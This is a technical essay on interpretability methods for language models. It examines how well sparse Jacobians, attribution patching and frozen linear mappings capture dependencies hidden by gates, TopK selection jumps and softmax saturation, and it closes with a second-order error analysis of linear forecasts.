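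This addresses the worry about the penalty fairly well, at least for that layer. It does not settle the objection about random networks, because the argument is about how the penalty affects a Jacobian, not how training the language model affects it. Farnik agreed that more data on that comparison would be useful, and did not consider the comparison a central claim of the paper. She also proposed dividing each Jacobian by its $L_4$ or $L_\infty$ norm before counting, so that the threshold is relative to the largest entries. She thought $L_2$ less suitable because it depends too much on the many ordinary entries.

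The same reader pointed out that even these corrections depend on the coordinates of the activation space. Suppose we stretch all activations by a factor of 10 along one output feature's direction and retrain the SAEs. The output feature's values and its Jacobian entries grow tenfold, although the computation is the same. Fixing decoder vectors at length 1 does not prevent this, because the stretch changes which vectors have length 1. This matters little when comparing two pairs of SAEs on the same layer, since both use the same activation space, but it matters more when comparing different models, including a trained network and a random one.

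### The single-feature test

To test larger changes directly, Farnik and colleagues took the feature values from a real token, picked one active input feature $j$ and one active output feature $i$, and varied $j$ while holding the other input features fixed. This gives a curve showing the value of $i$ as a function of $j$.

Each curve runs from 0 to $\max(5, s_j + 1)$, where $s_j$ is the feature's value on that token. The upper end was 5 in 92% of cases, about twice the median feature value of 2.5. A value of 0 removes the feature, and negative values are left out because the SAE does not produce them. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were linear, 10% were shaped like a JumpReLU, and 2% were neither. Most of that last 2% had slopes that changed slowly. Jacobian SAEs also gave a higher share of linear curves than ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to make the function more linear as well as sparser.

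In a second test, they subtracted 1 from the input feature and compared the size of the resulting change in the output feature with the Jacobian entry. For a linear function, the two are equal. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the two nearly agreed for 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5% agreed and 0.4% were scattered outliers. The other 2.1% formed a distinct cluster in which the Jacobian entry was near zero but the output changed a lot.

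These are curves with a jump near the feature's current value. Subtracting 1 moves the input across the threshold to the flat part, where the output is zero. The decoder and the MLP have no jumps, so the jump must come from the TopK step in the output encoder.

As in the earlier TopK example, one output feature can displace another. Suppose the encoder keeps 32 features, the lowest of which has a score of 1.02 before selection, and the best excluded feature has a score of 0.98. Raising the input feature by 1 lowers the excluded feature's score by 0.05 and has no effect on the other score. Lowering the input by 1 therefore raises the excluded feature's score to 1.03, and it displaces the other feature. The displaced feature's value drops from 1.02 to 0, while the new feature's value jumps from 0 to 1.03. The Jacobian entries for both features were zero before the change, the first because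 the input doesn't affect that feature's score and the second because that feature was inactive.

### How many edges the derivative misses

The 97.7% agreement rate has to be compared with the rate a trivial prediction would achieve. Most of the 1,024 pairs have almost no slope. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues give the average absolute entry for each pair of features, and the mean of these averages is 0.0019. At most 19% of pairs can therefore average 0.01 or more, since otherwise the mean would be higher. Someone who predicted no change for every pair would probably be within 0.01 of the truth about four times out of five. The 97.7% includes the many pairs that have no edge and show no change, which are the easiest to get right.

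A researcher who wants to know whether the sparse graph is complete needs a different number, the share of real edges that the Jacobian misses. In Pythia-70m, 2.1% of 1,024 pairs is about 21 pairs per token where the slope is near zero and the effect is large. If $N$ entries on that token exceed the threshold, the share of edges missed is roughly

$$\frac{21}{N + 21}$$

This is 5% when $N$ is 400, 17% when $N$ is 100 and 30% when $N$ is 50. Farnik and colleagues plot the average number of entries per token above 0.01 against $\lambda$, which gives the $N$ to use for a given $\lambda$.

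Their summary statistics also allow a rough estimate. At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the median pair has an average absolute entry of 0.0087, so a little under half of the pairs may exceed 0.01. That would put $N$ in the 400s and the missed share near 5%. In Pythia-410m, the limit of 19% gives an $N$ of at most about 195. The 2.3% of pairs on which slope and change disagreed come to about 24 per token. If nearly all of them are jumps, the missed share is at least a tenth. These estimates are loose because the statistics count each pair of features once, however many tokens it appears on. They do show that the problem can be worse where the Jacobian is sparser, because the same number of jumps makes up more of the graph when fewer entries pass the threshold.

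Subtracting 1 also crosses only some of the thresholds. The 10% of curves with a JumpReLU shape amount to about 102 pairs per token, each with a threshold between zero, where the feature is removed, and roughly twice a typical value. For some of these pairs, the Jacobian has a clear non-zero entry, so the edge is in the graph but its strength is wrong. For others, the slope is near zero, and only a change larger than 1 would reveal the edge.

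### Selection changes in other SAEs

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often a finite change alters the set of active features. The experiments use public TopK SAEs, trained without a Jacobian penalty, on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each pair of SAEs covers a whole transformer block, including both attention and the MLP. In 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs, setting one input feature to zero changed which output features were active.

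That is compatible with a 97.7% success rate because the two figures measure different things. Farnik and colleagues count pairs of features, whereas Li counts interventions, each of which affects many output features. Farnik's 21 jumps per token, divided among 32 input features, average about 0.7 output features dropping out per input feature moved. If each dropout came from a separate intervention, about two thirds of interventions would change the active set, even though the input feature is changed by 1 rather than removed entirely. The comparison is between different SAEs and different parts of the model, though.

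The jumps look even more important when changes are weighted by size. In Li's data, features that entered or left the active set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the total change, averaged over removals that altered the set. Entering features alone accounted for 33% to 39%. The 1,024 entries that a Jacobian SAE measures don't include pairs with an entering feature, because that feature is inactive at the start.

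The usual linearized attribution assumes that the same features stay active. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, its median error when a feature was removed was 74% of the size of the true change. The error fell to 12% when Li used the same slopes to predict the scores of all output features and then applied TopK again. When the feature's value was reduced by only a tenth, the usual prediction had an error of 1.7%. The slopes were therefore mostly adequate, and the main source of error was the assumption that the same features stay active. Results from SAEs that use ReLU instead of TopK support this reading. These SAEs have no jumps, and the usual prediction had an error of 7.5% after a removal.

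Whether such a jump counts as a missed edge depends on whether the claim is about $f_s$, whose output jumps, or the MLP, whose output changes smoothly. Much of the jump comes from the SAE. Li decoded the entering and leaving features back into the model's activation space and found that their combined change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activations. A change in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancelled the excess. When feature predictions were written back without that cancelling part on a test of subject-verb agreement, the more accurate ones predicted the model's output worse than the ordinary ones did.

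For a claim about the MLP, researchers can avoid the jumps by using each output feature's score before TopK, which also exists for inactive features. The table is then much larger, because it covers the 32 active inputs and every output feature in the dictionary, and most of its entries are for inactive features. A claim about the graph of active features has to include the jumps, since anyone who uses that graph to predict the effect of removing a feature will encounter them.

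### Whether the slope stays the same in other contexts

A straight line in the single-feature test shows that the slope does not depend on the value of the feature being moved, but it may still depend on the other features. For example, $x_1 x_2$ is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, but its slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the connection from $x_1$ disappears from the local graph on tokens where $x_2$ is zero. The local graph would therefore change from token to token even though every curve in the test would be a straight line.

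Farnik and colleagues recorded the Jacobian entry for each pair of features on every token where both were active, using 10,000 documents of web text. For each pair, they computed the entry's average size and its standard deviation across those tokens. The table gives the median of each quantity over pairs.

| Model and layer | Tokens per pair | Average absolute entry | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
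| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 |

The typical standard deviation is about a quarter of the typical entry in the two smaller models and nearly two fifths in the largest. Using means over pairs instead of medians gives somewhat higher ratios, from 0.29 to 0.46. So the slopes vary noticeably, but for a typical pair they don't seem to switch between zero and a large value the way they would in the selector.

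The low counts weaken this evidence considerably. Half the pairs occurred together on no more than two, three or six tokens, depending on the model. A standard deviation calculated from two or three values is very uncertain and on average too low, and the few tokens may come from similar contexts. The mean counts are much higher, from 63 to 179, because a few pairs occur together very often. Reporting the variation separately for these frequent pairs, and including deliberately varied contexts, would give a better test.

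Moderate variation can also change the graph if it shows only entries above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, an entry that averages 0.0087 with a standard deviation of 0.0022 will appear as an edge on some tokens and not on others, although the MLP's response has hardly changed. A researcher who sees local edges change between tokens should check whether the entries were close to the threshold before concluding that the layer selects between inputs.

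### A replication on a small model

Fillingham and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs independently and judged them by removing edges instead of counting Jacobian entries. Their four-layer transformer had 216,000 parameters and predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They ranked the edges between each pair of SAEs by integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path instead of using it at a single point. They then kept only the top $n$ edges, for a range of $n$, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the original. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means fewer edges are enough to approximate the original predictions.

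Summed over the four MLPs, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the middle layers and 14.1% worse in the last layer. In the first layer they scored about seven times as high, though both scores were very small. Fillingham and colleagues suspect a badly chosen penalty coefficient in that layer. The researchers had tuned the coefficient for each pair using the score itself, which should favour Jacobian SAEs.

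An improvement of 8.5% is much less than the drop in large Jacobian entries would suggest. The comparison is inexact because the score also gets worse when the SAEs reconstruct the activations poorly, and the penalty harms the output SAE. A model this small may also have less structure to find. Even so, the result is a reason to measure the benefit of a sparse Jacobian by removing edges rather than infer it from the number of small derivatives.

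Extending the method beyond a bare MLP has been harder. The short formula for the Jacobian relies on functions that act on each entry separately, but the normalization step before an MLP mixes all the entries of its input. Fillingham and colleagues replaced that step with one that acts on each entry separately, and derived a formula that also includes the connection carrying the input around the MLP. They report that they still could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks.

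### What the single-feature tests leave out

Farnik and colleagues moved one feature at a time, so their tests do not cover changing several features at once. They also sampled only pairs in which both features were already active. The same method can test the other pairs, because one evaluation of the MLP and the output encoder gives the values of all output features. Recording the inactive ones too would reveal every feature that becomes active. For 32 active input features and 20 values of each, a full set of curves takes 640 evaluations of a single layer per token.

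This is practical on a sample of tokens, and direct computation may even be faster than predicting from derivatives. Li timed 48 interventions at one position on a data-centre graphics card. Rerunning the transformer block for each intervention took 2.9 milliseconds in total, while predicting the results from derivatives and reapplying TopK took 10.3 milliseconds.

Testing the inactive input features takes more computation, because there are tens of thousands of them. Adding one to the 32 active features also gives 33 values, and $\tau_k$ would discard one of them unless the researcher leaves out $\tau_k$ or removes an active feature first. Swapping an active feature for one that often appears in similar text would stay closer to what the model encounters than adding a random feature to the existing 32.

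Another limit is that none of the tests on Jacobian SAEs used a model with gated MLPs. In *All of Jacob Dunefsky's Comments + Replies*, Dunefsky asked whether the method would work as well on such models. He noted evidence that transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active substitutes trained to predict a layer's output from its input, do worse on them. He suggested that gated functions might make sparse mappings harder to learn in both cases because they are more flexible. Farnik and colleagues expect the method to be fairly easy to extend to gated MLPs. That is plausible for the formula, which needs only one more term from the product rule. It is less clear that the curves would stay straight, because an input feature in a gated MLP can affect both of the quantities that the layer multiplies together.

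## Recognising gates and saturation behind a zero derivative

A Jacobian entry near zero may mean that the output does not use that input at all, that another input is holding a gate closed, or that the output has reached a limit. Sweeping one feature at a time, as Farnik and colleagues did, distinguishes some of these cases but not others.

### AND, OR and a gate

The table shows the main cases using three small functions. The inputs of the AND and the gated product rise from 0 to 1, and those of the OR fall from 1 to 0. The last three columns give the change in the output.

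| Function | Start | Slopes | First input alone | Second input alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AND: $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR: $\min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gated product: $\text{sigmoid}(10(g - 0.5)) \cdot v$ | $g = 0,\ v = 0$ | 0 and 0.007 | 0 | +0.007 | +0.993 |

In the AND, the neuron's pre-activation is −1 when both inputs are 0. Raising one input to 1 brings it to 0, where the ReLU output is still 0. A longer sweep would detect the dependence, since the output is 2 at $x_1 = 3$. A sweep from 0 to 1 would also detect it if the other input were already partly on. With $x_2 = 0.5$, for example, the output begins to rise once $x_1$ passes 0.5. This short sweep fails only when $x_2$ is exactly zero, so from a random point in the square it would almost always detect the dependence. But SAE features are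 not spread evenly over a square, and most of them are exactly zero on any given token.

ANDs of more inputs are harder to find. The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_5 - 4)$ responds to a sweep of $x_1$ from 0 to 1 only if the other four inputs add up to more than 3. If each of them is either 0 or 1, only one of the 16 combinations meets this condition.

A smooth activation function doesn't solve the problem. With GeLU in place of ReLU, the slope of the two-input AND at $(0, 0)$ is −0.083 in each input. That is now large enough in magnitude to pass a threshold of 0.01, but it has the wrong sign. A linear forecast from this slope says the output will fall by 0.17 when both inputs are raised to 1, but it actually rises by 1.

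At $(1, 1)$, sweeping one input of the OR doesn't reveal that the output depends on it, however long the sweep. The inputs sum to 2 and the output is capped at 1, so removing or raising either input alone changes nothing. Starting from $(1, 0)$ does reveal the dependence, because removing $x_1$ there takes the output from 1 to 0. If two features carry the same information and nearly always occur together, ordinary text rarely provides such a starting point, so the researcher has to remove both features to see that either one matters.

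In the gated product, $g$ controls how much of $v$ gets through. The slope in $v$ is 0.007 at $g = 0$ and 0.993 at $g = 1$. If a researcher sweeps $v$ from 0 to 5 with the gate closed, the output rises in a straight line to 0.033. This curve would count as linear in Farnik and colleagues' test, its slope would match the Jacobian exactly, and the edge would fall below a threshold of 0.01. With the gate open, the same sweep ends at 4.97.

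A sweep of $g$ works better if $v$ is not zero. At $v = 1$, opening the gate raises the output by 0.987, although extrapolating from the slope at $g = 0$ predicts a rise of only 0.066. At $v = 0$, the gate has nothing to let through, so the output does not change with $g$. Sweeping $v$ twice, once with the gate closed and once with it open, shows the whole dependence, but the researcher first has to know which feature is the gate.

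### Looking at the neurons behind an entry

For an MLP without gates, the quantities that make up the Jacobian help to identify why an entry is small. Each entry is a sum over neurons,

$$J_{ij} = \sum_n o_{in}\, d_n\, r_{nj}$$

where $r_{nj}$ (from input feature $j$ to neuron $n$), $d_n$ (the neuron's own slope) and $o_{in}$ (from the neuron to output feature $i$, before any TopK step) are the rates in the earlier formula for Jacobian SAEs. Two further sums are worth computing from the same numbers:

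$$A_{ij} = \sum_n |o_{in}\, d_n\, r_{nj}|, \qquad P_{ij} = \sum_n |o_{in}\, r_{nj}|$$

If $P_{ij}$ is zero, no neuron connects the two features, and the edge is absent at every input. If $P_{ij}$ is large and $A_{ij}$ is small, neurons connect the features but are off. The AND is an example, with $P = 1$ and $A = 0$. If $A_{ij}$ is large and the Jacobian entry is small, the connections are active but their contributions cancel. A ReLU layer can compute the OR as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ both neurons are on, so a check for switched-off neurons would find none. One neuron contributes +1 to the slope and the other −1, so $P$ and $A$ are both 2 while the entry is 0.

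In a real layer, $P_{ij}$ is almost never close to zero. If each of 4,096 neurons makes a contribution of size 0.001, $P_{ij}$ is about 4.1, although with random signs the contributions would typically sum to only about 0.06. This accidental cancellation should persist when a different set of neurons is on, because another large set would cancel about as well. The OR's cancellation would not persist, because switching off its second neuron leaves nothing to cancel the first neuron's contribution. The sums are therefore better for choosing which pairs to test than for concluding that an edge is absent.

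### Gated MLPs

Gates like the one in the table are built into the MLPs of many current models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen as model families that use SwiGLU, the commonest gated design. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the layer as

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = g \cdot \text{sigmoid}(g)$$

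where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. GeGLU is the same design with GeLU in place of SiLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, $g$ and $u$, and outputs $a = \text{SiLU}(g)\, u$. By the product rule, its slope in input $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j} = \text{SiLU}'(g)\; u\; w^{\text{gate}}_j + \text{SiLU}(g)\; w^{\text{up}}_j$$

An ungated neuron has one term here. The second term adds new ways for the slope to vanish.

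When the gate is closed, both terms of the derivative are small unless $u$ is large. At $g = -5$, for example, SiLU is −0.033 and its slope is −0.027. Both terms are exactly zero when the neuron is at rest, with $g = u = 0$. From there the neuron acts as an AND, because raising either $g$ or $u$ alone to 2 leaves the output at 0, while raising both gives $1.76 \times 2 = 3.52$. If one feature drives only $g$ and another drives only $u$, sweeping either one alone gives a flat output however far the sweep goes, so this AND is harder to detect with a sweep than the ReLU version.

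The two terms can also cancel. For large positive $g$, SiLU is close to $g$, so the neuron's output is close to the product of its two sums, $gu$. If a feature $x$ raises one sum and lowers the other, say $g = 5 + x$ and $u = 5 - x$, the output is about $25 - x^2$. Its slope at $x = 0$ is about zero, yet at $x = 3$ the output has fallen to about 16. A single-feature sweep detects this case because the curve is visibly bent.

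When a feature raises both sums, the slope is too large instead. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Let $X = 3$ feed two factors with weights 4 and 5, so that the product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. The slope is 120, so the predicted drop is $120 \times 3 = 360$. This is double the true drop because the product rule has two terms and each contributes the full 180. They propose halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including at the gate of an MLP. They concede that this is too coarse for a component that feeds mainly one factor. For a feature that drives only $u$, the ordinary prediction is already right, and halving it gives half the true effect.

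We can't assume that SwiGLU models have the straight curves that Farnik and colleagues found in Pythia, whose MLPs have no gates. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe gated neurons as approximately bilinear at high activations, meaning linear in the gate sum or the up sum when the other is fixed. When $u$ is positive, such a neuron responds most along the sum of its gate and up directions, where both factors grow together and the curve bends most. Performance also seems to depend on the part of the gate's range where this happens. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that suppressing the gate's large positive values made trained models of 9 and 30 million parameters worse.

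### Do sparse substitutes fit gated layers less well?

Dunefsky's question about Jacobian SAEs rested on evidence from transcoders, starting with *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its second appendix reports that, in the 2-billion-parameter model, replacing the MLPs with transcoders raised prediction loss more than replacing the MLPs' outputs with SAE reconstructions did, at the same number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had reported the opposite trend on GPT-2 Small, a model without gates.

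*Gemma Scope* lists several possible causes. Transcoders may work less well on larger models or newer architectures, such as those with gated MLPs. The JumpReLU activation may help SAEs more than transcoders. One of the two projects may have a bug in its code, or other details of training may have favoured SAEs. Gating is therefore only one possible cause, and the models compared also differed in size.

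Newer results on gated models also show a poor fit. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the two are proportional. Nearly all of this came from transcoder features that copy a single MLP neuron, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own. This is strong evidence that these transcoders don't reproduce the layer's local behaviour. It is weaker evidence about gates, because the study has no ungated models for comparison.

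Another line of work builds multiplication into the substitute. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with pieces of the form

$$\phi(e \cdot x - b)\; U V x$$

in which a gate $\phi$ multiplies a linear function of the whole input. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest version had a better trade-off between error and the number of active pieces than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On a different, 18-layer model, its Jacobian also matched the MLP's better. The results are preliminary. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) likewise reports that a substitute built on entrywise products significantly outperforms transcoders in accuracy at a given sparsity.

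If gates make a layer harder for transcoders to approximate, substitutes with their own gates should do better. But these substitutes can also have higher rank. Each active transcoder feature adds one input direction and one output direction, so with 32 active features the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 32. A single active piece in Lindsey and colleagues' design can have a rank of several hundred, which would help on an ungated MLP too. Isolating the effect of gating would require training the same model with and without gates and fitting the same substitutes to both. Until then, the existing evidence makes it reasonable to suspect gates. A researcher with a sparse Jacobian from a SwiGLU model should repeat the linearity tests on that model rather than rely on Pythia's figures.

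### Saturated attention

An MLP contains no softmax, but a claim about a whole transformer block has to cover attention, where saturation can be extreme. An attention head compares a query vector at one token with a key vector at each token it can read from. This gives a score $a_j$ for each of them, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

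The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors with these weights.

If two tokens' scores differ by 10, softmax gives the lower one a weight of 0.000045. The derivative of that weight with respect to its own score, $s(1 - s)$, is also 0.000045. Linear extrapolation therefore predicts that raising the lower score by 10, to match the other, will increase the weight by 0.00045. The weight actually rises to 0.5, so the predicted increase is about 1,100 times too small. A sweep of the lower score reveals this only if it covers most of the gap, since the weight is still 0.0067 after an increase of 5 and reaches 0.12 after an increase of 8.

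Researchers ran into this when they used gradients to search for circuits. The standard test, activation patching, replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect on the output. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt, so researchers often start with attribution patching, which uses the linearized attribution instead.

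Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared such estimates with measured effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. Many queries and keys with large measured effects had low estimates. For many of these, the patch had changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect from saturation.

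Their fix is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only after it. For each patched query or key, they compute the new attention weights and multiply the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the two-token example, this gives the true change of 0.5 instead of the forecast of 0.00045. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

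Kramár and colleagues measured the gain by how many runs it takes to find the most important components when a researcher checks them by activation patching in order of estimated importance. Their full method, AtP\*, did better than plain attribution patching. On the Barcelona prompts, the softmax fix accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

The rest of AtP\* deals with cancellation across layers. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimate is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Two of the neurons this correction recovered had direct effects 5.35 and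 12.2 times their total effects. Averaging over many prompts made it less useful, because the cancellations tended to be specific to one prompt.

The softmax fix makes the forecast for a single change more accurate, but it can't help when a single change truly has no effect. Edin and colleagues show that this also happens in attention. Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so that the head outputs 1. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores are suppressed, because the weight then moves to the third token. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and it has the same structure as the OR.

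The gradient shows why the slope vanishes. If $c_k$ is the rate at which the model's output $z$ changes with weight $k$, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(c_j - c_k)$$

Each term involves two tokens and is small if they contribute equally or if either token's weight is close to zero. For the first token, the term with the second is zero because $c_1 = c_2$, and the term with the third is zero because $s_3 = 0$.

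The GIM method recomputes the softmax during the backward pass at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by 2 to make the weights more even. With scores of 10, 10 and 0, this raises the gradient for the first score from about 0.00001 to roughly 0.001. That is still far smaller than the effect of suppressing both scores, but it distinguishes the first score from an irrelevant one. GIM also applies the halving rule for products and holds the normalization layers' scale factors constant.

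One measure in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is how much of the model's performance a method's circuits retain. GIM scored 2.13 on average on this measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path, and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on the benchmark's other measure.

Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, but correcting for it seems to explain only a small part of GIM's advantage. They removed GIM's components one at a time in a related task, ranking the words of a prompt by importance. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, which corrects for self-repair, to 0.37 without the constant normalization factors, and to 0.09 without the halving. On several other models, removing the softmax change made little difference or helped. They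 also note that a joint estimate measures something different from a single one, and is appropriate only if the change of interest would move several scores together.

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found saturation in EAP-IG itself. For an example connection in GPT-2, they measured the gradient along the straight path from the original activation to its replacement and found it close to zero over the first and last fifths. With only five sample points, much of the average comes from regions where the output barely changes. Their method chooses each step using the model's gradient, to keep the path away from flat regions.

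The benefit varied widely between tasks. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one person is about to give something to another, and has to name the recipient. With 97.5% of the connections in GPT-2 Small removed, circuits from the new method kept 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for ordinary gradients. On a task about comparing years, the figures were 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%. The new method took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Flat stretches do not bias a path average if there are enough sample points, so it would be useful to test EAP-IG with five times as many.

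### Exact linear accounts that hold the gates fixed

Some researchers treat gates differently: they record each gate's value on a given prompt and hold it constant. What remains of the model is linear. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies this to whole language models. Each operation in a model such as Llama 3 has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. For SwiGLU, Golden freezes the SiLU factor and leaves $u$ free. For attention, he freezes the softmax weights and leaves the values free, and for normalization he freezes the scale factor. He then computes the Jacobian with these quantities held constant, and multiplying it by the input embeddings gives back the model's output:

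$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $J_i^+$ is the matrix for that token. The relative error is below $10^{-13}$ for models of up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reported a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ with less precise arithmetic, so the remaining error seems to come from rounding.

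In the gated product, freezing the gate at $g = 1$ gives the linear account $0.993\,v$, which is exact for any $v$ as long as $g$ stays at 1. At $v = 2$, the output is 1.987. If $g$ then drops to 0, the account still gives 1.987, but the true output is 0.013.

The frozen account has no term for $g$. At $g = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the true slope in $g$ is 5, but the frozen Jacobian has a zero there. Zeros in a frozen Jacobian are therefore weaker evidence than zeros in an ordinary one, because freezing can erase a dependence that the ordinary derivative would show. Interpreting a sparse Jacobian thus requires knowing whether it came from a model with frozen parts.

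Different linear accounts can also match a neuron's output exactly at one input while crediting different features. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has $g = 2$, supplied entirely by feature A, and $u = 3$, supplied entirely by feature B. Its output is $1.762 \times 3 = 5.285$. Freezing the SiLU factor gives $1.762\,u$, which credits the whole output to B. But SiLU is $g$ times a sigmoid, and freezing the sigmoid and $u$ instead gives $2.642\,g$, which also equals 5.285 but credits it all to A. The tiny error therefore can't show which feature matters, and removing either one takes the output to zero.

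Golden acknowledges that the matrices hold only at the input where he computed them and become extremely different a short distance away. He argues that this is less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always tokens, so nobody needs to know what happens between two tokens. That is a fair defence of the account as a description of one prompt. It doesn't help predict the effect of replacing one token with another, which requires new matrices, or the effect of changing the model's internal features, whose values vary continuously.

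Golden's stronger evidence is the content of the matrices. They are close to low rank, so a few directions account for most of their output. For the prompt *The bridge out of Marin is the*, the leading directions correspond to words such as *bridge*, *highway* and *exit*. He also computed a matrix from the phrase *The Golden Gate* and mixed its output into the middle of Qwen 3 8B while the model continued *Here is a painting of the*. The model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. These were pilot results with one example for each of three models. They indicate that the frozen matrices carry usable information about content, but the matrices could still be wrong about what would move a gate.

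Attribution graphs use the same technique for a different purpose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, add correction terms so that the outputs match the original model's exactly on one prompt, and freeze the attention weights and normalization factors. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear, before the second feature's own threshold is applied, and they draw these effects as a graph. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away. They also warn that a perfect match on the prompt does not guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original model.

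In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model is given *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* and completes the acronym with *DAG*. The word *National* has almost no influence on the answer in their graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which their graphs leave out because they freeze the attention weights. A missing edge in such a graph can therefore mean that the influence passes through those weights.

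Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing as a way to split a hard problem into two questions, what information moves between tokens given where each head attends, and why it attends there. Their graphs address only the first. They also test the graphs by changing features in the original model, and report that the effects generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. GIM provides another argument for freezing. When a component is removed, normalization amplifies what remains, so the ordinary gradient can understate the component's contribution. Holding the normalization factor constant removes that compensation, and it gave better rankings in most of Edin and colleagues' comparisons.

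Frozen gradients can also serve as a first filter before interventions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) picks candidate neurons in Pythia-1B by freezing normalization, attention weights and the gating part of GeLU. The resulting ranking shared 44 of its top 50 neurons with a ranking by integrated gradients, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 in both. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the filter missed, because the causal tests that produced the circuit started from the filter's candidates. Patching a random sample of the rejected neurons, including some in groups, would help estimate how many gates and redundant inputs the filter missed.

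## Estimating and correcting the linearization error

The error of a linear forecast depends on how fast the slope varies along the change, which a researcher can estimate without making the change. Zhang and Wang turned this estimate into a correction and tested it on language models of up to 9 billion parameters. The correction usually helps, but not where the function is flat, which is where a sparse Jacobian is most likely to mislead.

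### The second-order term

As before, $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$ is the linear forecast of $\Delta$, the true effect on a score $M$ of changing an activation $a$ by $\delta$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second partial derivatives of $M$. Following $M$ along the straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and integrating by parts gives the exact error:

$$E = \Delta - \hat\Delta = \int_0^1 (1-t)\; \delta^\top H(a + t\delta)\, \delta \; dt$$

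If the Hessian kept its starting value all the way, the integral would be $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H(a)\,\delta$. The rest of the error comes from the Hessian changing along the line. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Since the integral of $(1-t)\,t$ from 0 to 1 is 1/6,

$$E = \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H(a)\, \delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

Halving the change therefore divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

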